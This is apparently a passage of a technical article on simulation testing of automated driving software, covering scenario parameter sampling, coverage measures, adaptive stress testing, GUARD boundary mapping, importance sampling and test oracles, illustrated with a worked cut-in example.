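Ranges can come from regulations, physical limits or recordings of traffic. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) uses driving data to limit cut-ins to gaps of up to 90 m, with the other car between 20 m/s slower and 10 m/s faster than the ego vehicle. The 3,640 cut-ins, with gaps of 5 to 30 m and closing speeds of 2 to 15 m/s, span 12% of the area within those limits. Much of the rest is harmless because the gap is large or growing, but the grid also omits closing speeds between 15 and 20 m/s.

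A distribution also shows how often each value occurs. A common way to estimate one is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over every recorded value and averages the curves. Because bell curves never reach zero, the result can give some probability to impossible values, such as a negative speed. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* prevents this for some parameters by transforming them first. A logarithm would work, for example, because converting back always gives a positive number.

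Parameters often depend on each other. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, covers studies that treat them as independent and others that model the dependence. Suppose half of the recorded cut-ins happened in traffic jams, with both cars at about 5 m/s, and half in free-flowing traffic, with both at about 30 m/s. If testers draw the two speeds independently, a quarter of their scenarios have the ego vehicle approaching at 30 m/s while the other car travels at 5 m/s, which never happened in the recordings. Such a scenario may still be a useful test, but testers can't use its share of the batch to estimate how often it happens on the road.

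Even a careful estimate of how scenario parameters are distributed can leave the collision risk uncertain. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) fitted two distributions to the same 2,916 motorway cut-ins, each described by four parameters. One distribution came from kernel density estimation and the other from a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complex one. The estimated probability that a simulated driver would crash was about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with the normalizing flow.

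The normalizing flow fitted the remaining data better overall, but for the most extreme cut-ins the two methods performed about equally well once they had more than 40% of the data. The true value is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate is closer. Collisions happen at the edges of the distribution, where there are few recordings, so each estimate depends heavily on how the method extrapolates from the data. This is a serious problem for estimating a crash rate, but it matters less to testers who only want to find failures, since they can test extreme values as often as they like.

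Some combinations of parameter values make no sense, such as an overtaking car that is slower than the car it overtakes. The definition by Menzel and colleagues allows conditions between parameters that rule these out, as well as correlations, such as between lane width and curve radius. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners largely ignored these options, and the industry's standard format for logical scenarios left them out.

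Testers can instead draw values at random and discard any combination that breaks a rule. If the other car must be slower than the ego vehicle and they draw both speeds from the same range, they discard about half the combinations. With stricter rules, they may discard almost all of them, and Neurohr and colleagues point out that this method might never produce a valid scenario. Choosing parameters that cannot conflict is often easier. For example, drawing the ego vehicle's speed and the closing speed, instead of each car's speed, guarantees that the other car is slower.

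### How fast the variants multiply

A grid that tests m values of each of n parameters needs mⁿ runs. Three parameters with ten values each need 1,000 runs, and ten parameters need 10 billion. Fadaie cites a 2017 BMW figure of up to 2 million scenarios a day. At that rate, 10 billion runs would take almost 14 years. BMW's figure also included hardware-in-the-loop, proving-ground and fleet tests, so its capacity for simulation alone may have been lower.

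A company that increases its computing capacity tenfold can add only one more parameter with ten values. Testers therefore have to choose a small part of the grid or choose points in some other way.

### Grids, random samples, Halton points and pairwise tests

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing a grid's step size, since smaller steps require more runs and larger steps leave more of the space untested. Testing only the grid points also relies on results changing smoothly between them, which is not always true of driving software. Suppose the software switches from one sensor to another when a car is about 12.5 m away, and loses track of any car that enters the lane between 12.2 and 12.8 m ahead. A grid with 1 m steps would test 12 m and 13 m and miss the fault at every speed and lane-change duration.

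Random sampling avoids fixed steps but leaves some parts of the parameter space empty by chance. Space-filling designs spread the points more evenly. One of these, the Halton sequence, repeatedly divides each parameter's range into equal parts, using a different prime number for each parameter. If the prime is 2 and the gap ranges from 5 to 30 m, the sequence starts with the midpoint, 17.5 m, followed by 11.25 m and 23.75 m, and then the midpoints of the remaining intervals.

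Pairwise testing keeps a fixed list of values for each parameter but requires only that every pair of values from two different parameters occur in at least one run. For the cut-in, this takes 364 runs, one for each combination of the 26 gaps and 14 closing speeds. The ten lane-change durations rotate through these runs so that each also occurs with every gap and every closing speed.

The table compares the designs on the hypothetical sensor fault.

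| Design | Runs | Different gaps tested | Widest untested stretch | Runs that hit the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 3,640 | 26 | 1 m | 0 |
| Coarse grid, 7 values each | 343 | 7 | 4.2 m | 0 |
| Pairwise, full grid's values | 364 | 26 | 1 m | 0 |
| Random | 364 | 364 | about 0.4 m | about 9 |
| Halton | 364 | 364 | 0.1 m | 8 |

The full grid uses ten times as many runs as the random sample and still misses the fault, because it repeats the same 26 gaps. But this example suits random and Halton points, since the fault depends on a single parameter. If the fault also required a closing speed within a particular 1 m/s range and a duration within a particular tenth of its range, 364 random runs would have only a 6.5% chance of finding it, and 3,640 would have a 49% chance. For such faults, testers need searches that use earlier results to choose the next run.

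Grids are still useful for comparisons. Neighboring points differ in only one parameter, so an engineer can see how changing only the gap affects the verdict.

Pairwise testing works best with many parameters that each have a short list of values. For ten parameters with ten values each, 121 runs can cover every pair of values, compared with 10 billion runs for the full grid. However, these runs can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. Any three of these parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 runs can include at most 12% of them.

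*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) combines these ideas in a framework where each scenario is a short program. A tester can declare the light intensity as any value from 0.2 to 1.0 and the number of lanes as 2, 4 or 6, and Paracosm generates the concrete scenarios. It chooses values at random for discrete parameters and uses Halton points for continuous ones.

If a scenario has N yes-or-no parameters, 2ᵏ(k log N − log δ) random runs cover every combination of values for every set of k parameters with probability at least 1 − δ. Twenty parameters have more than a million possible combinations, but 43 random runs have at least a 99% chance of covering every combination of values for every pair of parameters.

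For continuous parameters, Majumdar and colleagues scale each range to 0–1 and measure dispersion, the volume of the largest box containing no test points. They tested a neural network that steered a car toward a jaywalking pedestrian, varying the pedestrian's walking speed (2 to 10 m/s) and the car's distance when the pedestrian set off (30 to 60 m). With 100 runs each, random sampling had a dispersion of 0.092 and Halton sampling 0.041. An empty box spanning 10 m of distance would cover 2.2 m/s of walking speed at a dispersion of 0.092, and about 1 m/s at 0.041. Halton sampling found ten failures and random sampling seven, too small a difference to show that Halton sampling generally finds more.

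In a second test, a similar network drove a car that followed another, while Paracosm varied five parameters, including fog. In the 51 runs with lighter fog, the car had 12 collisions and failed to drive at least 5 m once. In the 49 runs with denser fog, it had no collisions but failed to drive 5 m in 15 runs. Checking only for collisions would have made the software look safer in denser fog.

### Measuring coverage of a parameter space

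After a batch of runs, testers want to know how much of the parameter space they have explored. Many measures divide each parameter's range into bins and count how many contain a test. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines these counts for five parameters into a single index and applies it to more than 1,000 runs. Such an index can be misleading if bins are counted separately for each parameter. Suppose three parameters have ten bins each, and ten runs use the first bin of all three, then the second bin of all three, and so on. These runs cover every bin of each parameter, but only 10% of the two-parameter combinations and 1% of the three-parameter combinations.

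*WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulators based on learned world models, therefore includes pairs:

coverage = α × (weighted average for single categories) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs).

With α = 0.5 and equal weights, the ten runs would score 55%. *WM-Cov* uses categories such as interaction type, risk level and failure mode instead of raw parameters. It also records whether a run is valid evidence, which matters when a generated video may show impossible events. However, if each failure mode has its own bin, software that rarely fails will leave many bins empty, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor testing.

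Bin size affects every such score. The cut-in grid fills every bin if the gap bins are 1 m wide, but only 26 of 50 if they are 0.5 m wide. *DiCriTest* (2025) illustrates its method with two parameters divided into five and four intervals, and counts the tests in each of the 20 cells to find the empty ones. A filled cell may still contain untested dangers. For example, at a closing speed of 8 m/s, braking can't prevent a crash if the gap is below 9.33 m. A pass at 9.9 m fills the cell from 9 to 10 m but leaves 9.2 m untested.

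*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter ratio: the number of different tests verified as safe divided by the minimum number needed for the whole operational design domain. Each test would represent a small volume of the space around it. Where no safe result seems possible, testers would have to confirm that no driver could have avoided the crash. The proposal assumes agreement on how large that volume should be, which Zhao and colleagues call optimistic. Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that systematic methods for choosing values offered no way to determine meaningful coverage, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still cites this as an open challenge.

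Testers should also calculate coverage from what happened in each run, not from what they requested. If the driving software slows the vehicle before the cut-in, a run planned for a closing speed of 8 m/s may take place at 6 m/s. The 8 m/s bin then stays empty even though the run is complete.

### What a sweep leaves out

A sweep varies only what someone thought to make a parameter, so even full coverage of the parameter space leaves out some of what can happen on the road. In all 3,640 cut-ins, the other car holds its speed after changing lanes, so a finer grid of gaps, speeds and durations would not show what happens if it brakes. At a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s, the ego vehicle avoids a collision with 2.67 m to spare. If the other car brakes at 3 m/s² from the moment it enters the lane, the ego vehicle hits it about 1.4 s later, even if the ego vehicle brakes fully after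 half a second.

Adding the missing parameter fixes only that omission. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither road tests nor simulations can exhaustively cover all driving scenarios, even in a small operational design domain. ISO 34505 also includes coverage of functional and technical requirements and of the operational domain. Checking the scenarios against the listed requirements and domain conditions can reveal a missing category, such as rain or emergency vehicles, even when every parameter bin is full. Dangers that are missing from those lists as well would remain undetected by this check.

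Varying the positions and speeds of other vehicles doesn't test perception either. If the simulator supplies true positions, as Piazzoni and colleagues' can, even thickening the fog would not make a pedestrian harder to detect.

Majumdar and colleagues show that such tests can miss the effect of lighting. They trained a neural network to recognize the road in camera images of a two-lane street with five other cars at noon. When they changed only the lighting, from noon to evening, the share of road pixels it recognized fell from 70% to 53.4%, and the share of other pixels it mistook for road rose from 5.1% to 22.4%.

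To find such weaknesses, testers have to vary light, weather and the appearance of objects, and render images for every run. Varying the sun's position, using two angles with ten values each, would turn the 3,640 cut-ins into 364,000. Rendering them all with OmniDreams would take about 37 days on the processor that could render the original batch in almost nine hours.

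## Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Most runs in a sweep cover scenarios that the software handles easily. Methods that use earlier results to choose the next run can find failures with far fewer runs. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals for such methods: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Testers may also want to find the boundary between passing and failing. A method that works well for one goal can give misleading results for another.

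In the cut-in example, suppose the closing speed is always 8 m/s, so the ego vehicle collides if the gap is below 9.33 m. A crash at 7 m shows that a failure exists, and 9.33 m is the failure boundary. Estimating how often the vehicle would crash on the road also requires knowing how often drivers cut in and leave a gap below 9.33 m. If the gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 5 m, about 1.8 in 100,000 cut-ins end in a collision.

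A search might produce crashes in 300 of 1,000 runs, but this 30% reflects the search method used to select scenarios. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that accelerated testing can give misleading probabilities for this reason. Ordinary random testing can instead miss failures. If testers draw 1,000 gaps from the normal distribution, they have a 98% chance of seeing no crash and may conclude that the software has no failures.

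### Driving the safety margin down

The simplest searches treat testing as an optimization problem. The tester supplies the parameter ranges and a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to another car, and the program looks for the scenario with the lowest margin. Many of the tools that Zhong and colleagues list use evolutionary algorithms for this, which work as follows:

1. Run a group of randomly chosen scenarios and calculate the margin of each.
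2. Keep the scenarios with the lowest margins.
3. Create new scenarios by combining their parameter values and making small random changes.
4. Run the new scenarios and repeat until the margin stops falling or the budget runs out.

For example, let the margin be the gap minus the distance the ego vehicle needs to slow down. A 12 m gap at a closing speed of 8 m/s leaves a margin of 2.67 m, a 14 m gap at 10 m/s leaves 0.67 m, and a 15 m gap at 6 m/s leaves 9 m. The algorithm keeps the first two scenarios. If it then combines the 12 m gap with the 10 m/s closing speed, the ego vehicle is 1.33 m short and crashes.

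Other tools use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the margin of each untested scenario and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then runs the scenario that looks most promising. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation takes minutes.

If the program continues after the first crash, it moves toward increasingly extreme scenarios. With the earlier ranges, it would end at a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, where no braking could prevent a collision. Testers therefore have to exclude unavoidable collisions.

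The search also needs a margin that falls gradually as danger increases. Applied Intuition's *A Computationally Efficient, Machine Learning-Based Approach to Identify Failure Cases* (2021) describes a commercial tool that, according to the company, can cut simulation costs by up to 90%. The company also says that the method works best when the software's response is well-behaved and fully deterministic, and that testers rarely know in advance what the response looks like.

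A more sophisticated search isn't always better than random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated a study in which reinforcement learning, combined with a search for several kinds of failure at once, had beaten random testing, but did not find the same advantage. A redesigned version using deep reinforcement learning did beat random testing, so the result depended on how well the algorithm suited the problem.

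### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way to reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that failures are almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. The method therefore needs a probability model of everything that varies in the simulation, such as sensor noise and other drivers' actions. It then looks for the sequence of these disturbances, x₁ to x_T, that ends in a failure and has the highest value of

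p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T).

In the cut-in example, the gap is the only disturbance. Minimizing the margin finds the smallest gap allowed, while adaptive stress testing finds a gap just below 9.33 m, which is about 52 times as likely as a gap near 5 m.

Longer scenarios have too many possible sequences of disturbances to try them all, so the method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program receives a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed one. At each step, it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so once the program has found a failure, it can raise its total reward only by finding a more likely one.

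Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. The algorithm controls the run through the seeds of the random number generator:

1. From the initial state, the algorithm chooses a seed at each step. It either tries a new seed or reuses the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed, n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and N is the number of visits to this point in the tree. The constant c determines how strongly the algorithm favors seeds it has rarely tried.
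2. When the algorithm reaches a new point, it adds the point to the tree and finishes the run with random seeds.
3. It updates Q for every choice that led there.
4. After a fixed number of runs, it returns the sequence of seeds with the highest total reward, which engineers can replay.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They ran 2,000 search iterations for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Completing a fixed number of iterations without finding a failure therefore does not show that a system is safe.

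The 18% is not a failure rate either, because the search could choose the pilots' maneuvers. Lee and colleagues also cite ordinary simulations of almost six million encounters from the same statistical model, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about a thousandth of the search's figure. Even the most likely failure in an encounter can be extremely rare, and some that the search found were very unlikely in practice, such as those in which pilots first flew in the opposite direction to the one the system had told them to take.

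The same method can compare two versions of the software. It runs both with the same seeds and rewards the search program when the new version fails and the old one does not. This directs the search toward faults that the new version has introduced, instead of situations in which both versions fail.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. It compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The neural network found likelier collisions in all three scenarios, but its advantage in speed is much less clear. It needed 800,000 simulation steps in each of two scenarios, while a single tree search needed about 4.9 million in one and only 18,500 in the other. The paper reports 491 million steps for tree search in the first of these because it multiplies the average of 100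 searches by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result.

In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so these collisions were no reason to change the software. In the third, the software was at fault because the car ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. To find more such faults, testers can count only collisions for which the software is responsible, but this requires a precise definition of responsibility.

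Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, note that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures.

The probability model is another limitation. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, observe that many simulators don't expose the probabilities of their disturbances, and that errors in camera images or lidar data have too many dimensions to search directly. They run the simulation several times to learn a model of how far the perceived positions of objects differ from the true ones, and the search then varies these position errors instead of individual pixels. But if the learned model is wrong, the search may return an unlikely failure as the most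 likely one.

### Mapping the boundary with GUARD

A list of failures doesn't show which scenarios are safe. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) describes GUARD, a method from the self-driving truck company Waabi that divides the whole parameter space into regions where the software passes, where it fails, and where the outcome is unknown. GUARD uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a quantity at untested points from its values at tested ones. An earlier study, *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019), used a related model to find the boundary between passing and failing for a car approaching a traffic jam.

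The tester supplies the parameter ranges, a continuous safety measure f, a pass threshold γ, a confidence level α and a budget of tests. In Waabi's experiments, f was the smallest distance to another vehicle, γ was 1 m, α was 0.7 and the budget was 1,000 simulations.

For each point θ in the parameter space, the Gaussian process gives a predicted value μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ):

μ(θ) = kᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹Y

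σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − kᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹k.

Y is the list of results so far. The vector k holds the similarity between θ and each tested point, the matrix K holds the similarities among the tested points, and I is the identity matrix. The term ε allows for noise, such as small differences between repeated runs. In effect, μ is a weighted combination of earlier results, with more weight on scenarios similar to θ, and σ grows with distance from the tested points.

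GUARD then proceeds as follows:

1. It scales every parameter to a range of 0 to 1 and runs 200 tests where σ is largest.
2. It adjusts the similarity function to fit the results, since a small change in one parameter may matter more than the same change in another.
3. It runs the test with the highest value of βσ(θ) − |μ(θ) − γ|, where β is 0.5. This favors points that are uncertain or close to the boundary.
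4. It updates the Gaussian process after each test and readjusts the similarity function after every 50.
5. After 1,000 tests, it labels a point "pass" if the probability of passing is at least α, "fail" if the probability of failing is at least α, and "unknown" otherwise.

The probability of passing is Φ((μ − γ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the model predicts a distance of 1.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m for one scenario, and 4 m with a standard deviation of 1 m for another. The scores in step 3 are 0 and −2.5, so GUARD tests the first scenario, although its prediction is more certain. The first scenario's probability of passing is only 69%, so the scenario would remain unknown without a further test.

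Tu and colleagues compared GUARD with five other methods by testing a motion planner in ten five-parameter scenarios, including several cut-ins and merges. The other methods included pairwise (two-way) testing; three-way testing, which extends pairwise testing to sets of three parameters; HiddenGems, which uses a Gaussian process on a fixed grid; and conformal inference, which predicts outcomes in regions of varying size.

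| Method | Space labeled pass or fail | Failures identified | Predicted passes that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way testing | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way testing | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD was clearly the best, but it still missed about 41% of the failing region. From the published averages, it seems to have labeled roughly a quarter of the failing region "pass" and left the rest of the missed part unknown. The other methods did well with one or two parameters but fell behind as the number grew, because 1,000 tests allow only about four grid values for each of five parameters.

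The comparison may favor GUARD somewhat. The researchers calculated the correct answers by running simulations on a fine grid and interpolating between its points, which produces the kind of smooth surface that a Gaussian process assumes. A narrow fault between two grid points, like the sensor fault in the earlier example, would be missing from the correct answers as well.

Tu and colleagues also note that GUARD handles only one safety measure at a time and cannot handle discrete parameters, such as vehicle type. Focusing on the boundary helped only modestly in these tests. A version that searched for the lowest margin instead still identified 52.4% of failures, probably because the failing regions were so small that even the worst failures lay close to the boundary.

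GUARD is useful for comparing software versions. When the researchers made the planner more aggressive, the share of the parameter space that GUARD labeled "fail" rose from 18.5% to 24.0%. The method also showed where the new planner failed but the old one had passed. These percentages give every part of the parameter space equal weight, so they are not crash rates. A cut-in at 6 m counts as much as one at 30 m, although drivers cut in at 30 m far more often.

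Testers can combine such a map with a probability distribution to estimate how often failures occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses one statistical model of the software's failures to search for failures, find the most likely one and estimate the total probability of failure. When failures are rare, small errors in the map can greatly distort the estimate. If 1 in 1,000 of drivers' cut-ins fell in a region wrongly labeled "pass", the estimate would omit 100 collisions per 100,000 cut-ins, far more than the 1.8 in the example.

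### Importance sampling

Testers can estimate a failure probability directly by drawing scenarios from the natural distribution p and counting the failures. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) gives the relative error of this estimate after n runs as √((1 − P)/(nP)), where P is the true failure probability.

In the cut-in example, the limit of 9.33 m is 20.67 m below the mean, or 4.134 standard deviations, which gives P ≈ 0.0000178. Estimating P with a relative error of 10% therefore requires about 5.6 million runs. At five minutes each, they would take one machine 53 years.

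Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution, q, in which failures are common, and corrects for this afterwards. Let F(x) be 1 if scenario x ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the integral of F(x) p(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) doesn't change it:

P = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last expression is the average of F(x) p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. Testers can therefore estimate P by

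P̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each failure has weight p(x)/q(x), which is small if q produces that scenario much more often than real traffic does. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose the testers draw gaps from a normal distribution with a mean of 9.33 m and the same standard deviation of 5 m. About half the runs now end in a collision. A collision at a gap just below 9.33 m has a weight of about 0.00019, and one at 5 m has a weight of about 0.0000054. The average weight over all runs, counting those without a collision as zero, is about 0.0000178.

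The number of runs needed depends on how much the weights vary. With c = 4.134, the average of the squared terms is exp(c²) × Φ(−2c) ≈ 1.80 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by P² gives 5.67, so a 10% relative error requires (5.67 − 1)/0.1² ≈ 467 runs, which take 39 hours instead of 53 years.

About 3% of the sampled gaps are negative, which would mean the cars overlap. Testers can count these as collisions without running the simulation. The assumed normal distribution gives such gaps a total probability of one in a billion, so they barely affect the result.

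### When the assumptions are wrong

The 10% error covers only sampling randomness. It assumes that p correctly describes how people drive, and small mistakes in p can have a large effect on the estimated probability of rare events.

| True distribution of gaps | Collisions per 100,000 cut-ins |
|---|---|
| As assumed: mean 30 m, standard deviation 5 m | 1.8 |
| Mean 28 m, standard deviation 5 m | 9.4 |
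| Mean 30 m, standard deviation 6 m | 28.6 |
| As assumed, but 1 in 1,000 drivers is aggressive (mean 12 m, standard deviation 3 m) | 20.5 |

In every case, the testers would still report 1.8 with an error of 10%. The aggressive drivers would be especially hard to notice, because a data set of 1,000 cut-ins has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Yet they cause about nine-tenths of the collisions. More simulation can't correct this, because the missing information is about real traffic.

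If better traffic data becomes available, the testers don't have to rerun the simulations, because the collisions remain the same and only the weights change. With a standard deviation of 6 m, the original 467 runs would give an estimate of about 28.6 per 100,000, with an error of about 8%. This works because those runs already cover the gaps that matter under the new distribution.

A poor choice of q causes a different error. Suppose a second fault makes the ego vehicle crash whenever a car cuts in between 40 and 40.5 m ahead. Under the assumed distribution, this happens in about 490 of 100,000 cut-ins. But a distribution centered on 9.33 m almost never produces a gap of 40 m, so the testers would report 1.8 collisions per 100,000 cut-ins instead of more than 490. Nothing in their 467 results would reveal the mistake. If they also ran 1,000 scenarios drawn from the assumed distribution,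 they would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one crash caused by the second fault.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator with an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs, not just in the limit of infinitely many. Such bounds usually depend on the largest possible weight. In this example, a collision at 40 m would have a weight of about 20 million, so the bound would show that 467 runs are not enough to rule out such a collision. The bound would not protect against errors in the traffic model.

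### Choosing where to sample

Choosing q was easy in the example because the boundary was already known, but in practice testers have to find a suitable q as they go. The cross-entropy method starts with the natural distribution, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them, and repeats until it reaches actual failures. In the cut-in example, the closest tenth of the runs have gaps below 23.6 m. A normal distribution fitted to them has a mean of about 21 m, and the closest tenth of the runs drawn from it have gaps below about 18.6 m. The intermediate levels resemble those in multilevel splitting, but the method changes the distribution of scenarios instead of copying runs.

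If there are two separate types of failure, the fitted distribution may concentrate on the less dangerous scenarios between them, or on one type alone. Kruse and colleagues address this by running a normalizing flow in reverse, so that they search a simple distribution instead of the complex one. They tested the method on a simulated robot, a drifting racing car and an F-16 with automatic ground avoidance, using at least a million ordinary simulations of each as a reference. They found that searching the simpler distribution used samples more efficiently and covered failures better.

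However, training the networks took between 100,000 and a million simulations. With a million, ordinary sampling alone could estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%. The network also learns how simulations end, so a new version of the driving software would probably require retraining.

For *From Research to Practice* (2026), researchers reviewed testing methods with industry practitioners, who said they already used subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting that doesn't need saved states. The paper reports that their main difficulty was scenarios with many parameters.

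Long drives make this difficulty worse because every step has its own weight and the weights multiply. Suppose other drivers' actions follow a normal distribution, and the tester shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations at each of 100 steps. The average squared weight is exp(100 × 0.3²), or about 8,100, so roughly 8,100 such runs provide as much information as one run with equal weights. If the tester shifts the mean at only ten steps, the number falls to 2.5. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) also concludes that existing importance sampling doesn't scale to long sequences, and presents a method in which the sampling distribution adapts to the current state of the simulation.

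### Learned adversaries

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations. Most moments in traffic are uneventful, so they kept only the training data from moments that could affect safety. The simulated road users behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous maneuver only when it is likely to matter.

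Importance sampling corrects for trained drivers making aggressive maneuvers more often than human drivers do. If a human driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment and the trained driver has a 1 in 10 chance, a resulting crash counts as 0.001 crashes. Without this correction, the crash rate would mostly measure how aggressive the trained drivers are.

The researchers drove real automated vehicles among virtual traffic on two test tracks. *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), from the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility, reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, but its headline gives a factor of 1,000. The reduction is larger for safer vehicles because they crash less often.

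Later work applied the approach to Autoware, the open-source driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 tests over 936 hours and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware's planning component, which received perfect information about its surroundings. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles in a simulated version of Mcity's test facility.

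*TeraSim* put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human average, and Liu and colleagues put it at about 1,000 times. The estimated crash rate itself fell by only 28%. The multiple fell further because *TeraSim* used a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles and Liu and colleagues used 3.00. The tests may also have differed in other ways, so the 28% drop may not be entirely due to changes in Autoware.

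Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against the overall rate of police-reported crashes. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. This supports the simulation's average rate of crashes between human drivers, but it doesn't show that the simulated drivers react realistically to Autoware, which brakes and waits differently from a person.

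Autoware's poor performance also makes this an easy test of the method. Autoware crashes three times per 1,000 miles, so ordinary simulation would need 33,000 miles to produce 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the crash rate with an error of about 10%. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles for the same number. Acceleration matters most for such vehicles, and an estimate for Autoware does not show how accurate the method would be for them.

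The same study separately tested 14 driving skills, with more cases at higher levels of risk. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic, used them to choose 36 combinations of distance and relative speed, and ran each combination three times. Autoware had no collisions but reacted too cautiously in 81% of cases. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, passing all of them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 8% on such cut-ins.

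Autoware passed only six of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. That rate is strong evidence of a fault, but not an estimate of how often Autoware would hit pedestrians, because the researchers chose many difficult cases.

The tests in continuous traffic also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which its developers then fixed. Such a fault can appear without any other driver doing something dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. Simulating aggressive drivers would do little to find such failures faster, so testers also need many runs in ordinary traffic.

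## Deciding whether a run passed, and why

Autoware's unexpected stops at roundabouts would have counted as passes if the testers had checked only for collisions. Failure counts, failure boundaries and crash rates all depend on the test oracle, which decides whether each run passed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that a driving test has no single correct answer. A car can avoid a pedestrian by stopping, slowing down or steering around them, so an algorithm has to decide which responses are acceptable. That algorithm is safety-critical, because if it accepts dangerous driving, the safety evidence will be wrong.

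### Building an oracle for the cut-in

Testers first choose which quantities, called signals, the simulator records at every step. For the cut-in, these could be the positions, speeds and dimensions of both cars. The dimensions matter if the simulator stores a car's position as a point at its center. When two cars 4.5 m long touch bumper to bumper, their centers are 4.5 m apart, so the crash would pass a rule that requires 2 m between centers.

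In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues call a vehicle safe in a scenario if it never comes within a distance r of any other object, where r depends on the safety goal. Setting r = 2 m for every object is too strict for a motorway. Two cars 1.9 m wide, centered in neighboring 3.5 m lanes, are only 1.6 m apart, so every overtake would fail. For the cut-in, testers can apply the rule to just the car ahead in the same lane and measure the distance along the lane.

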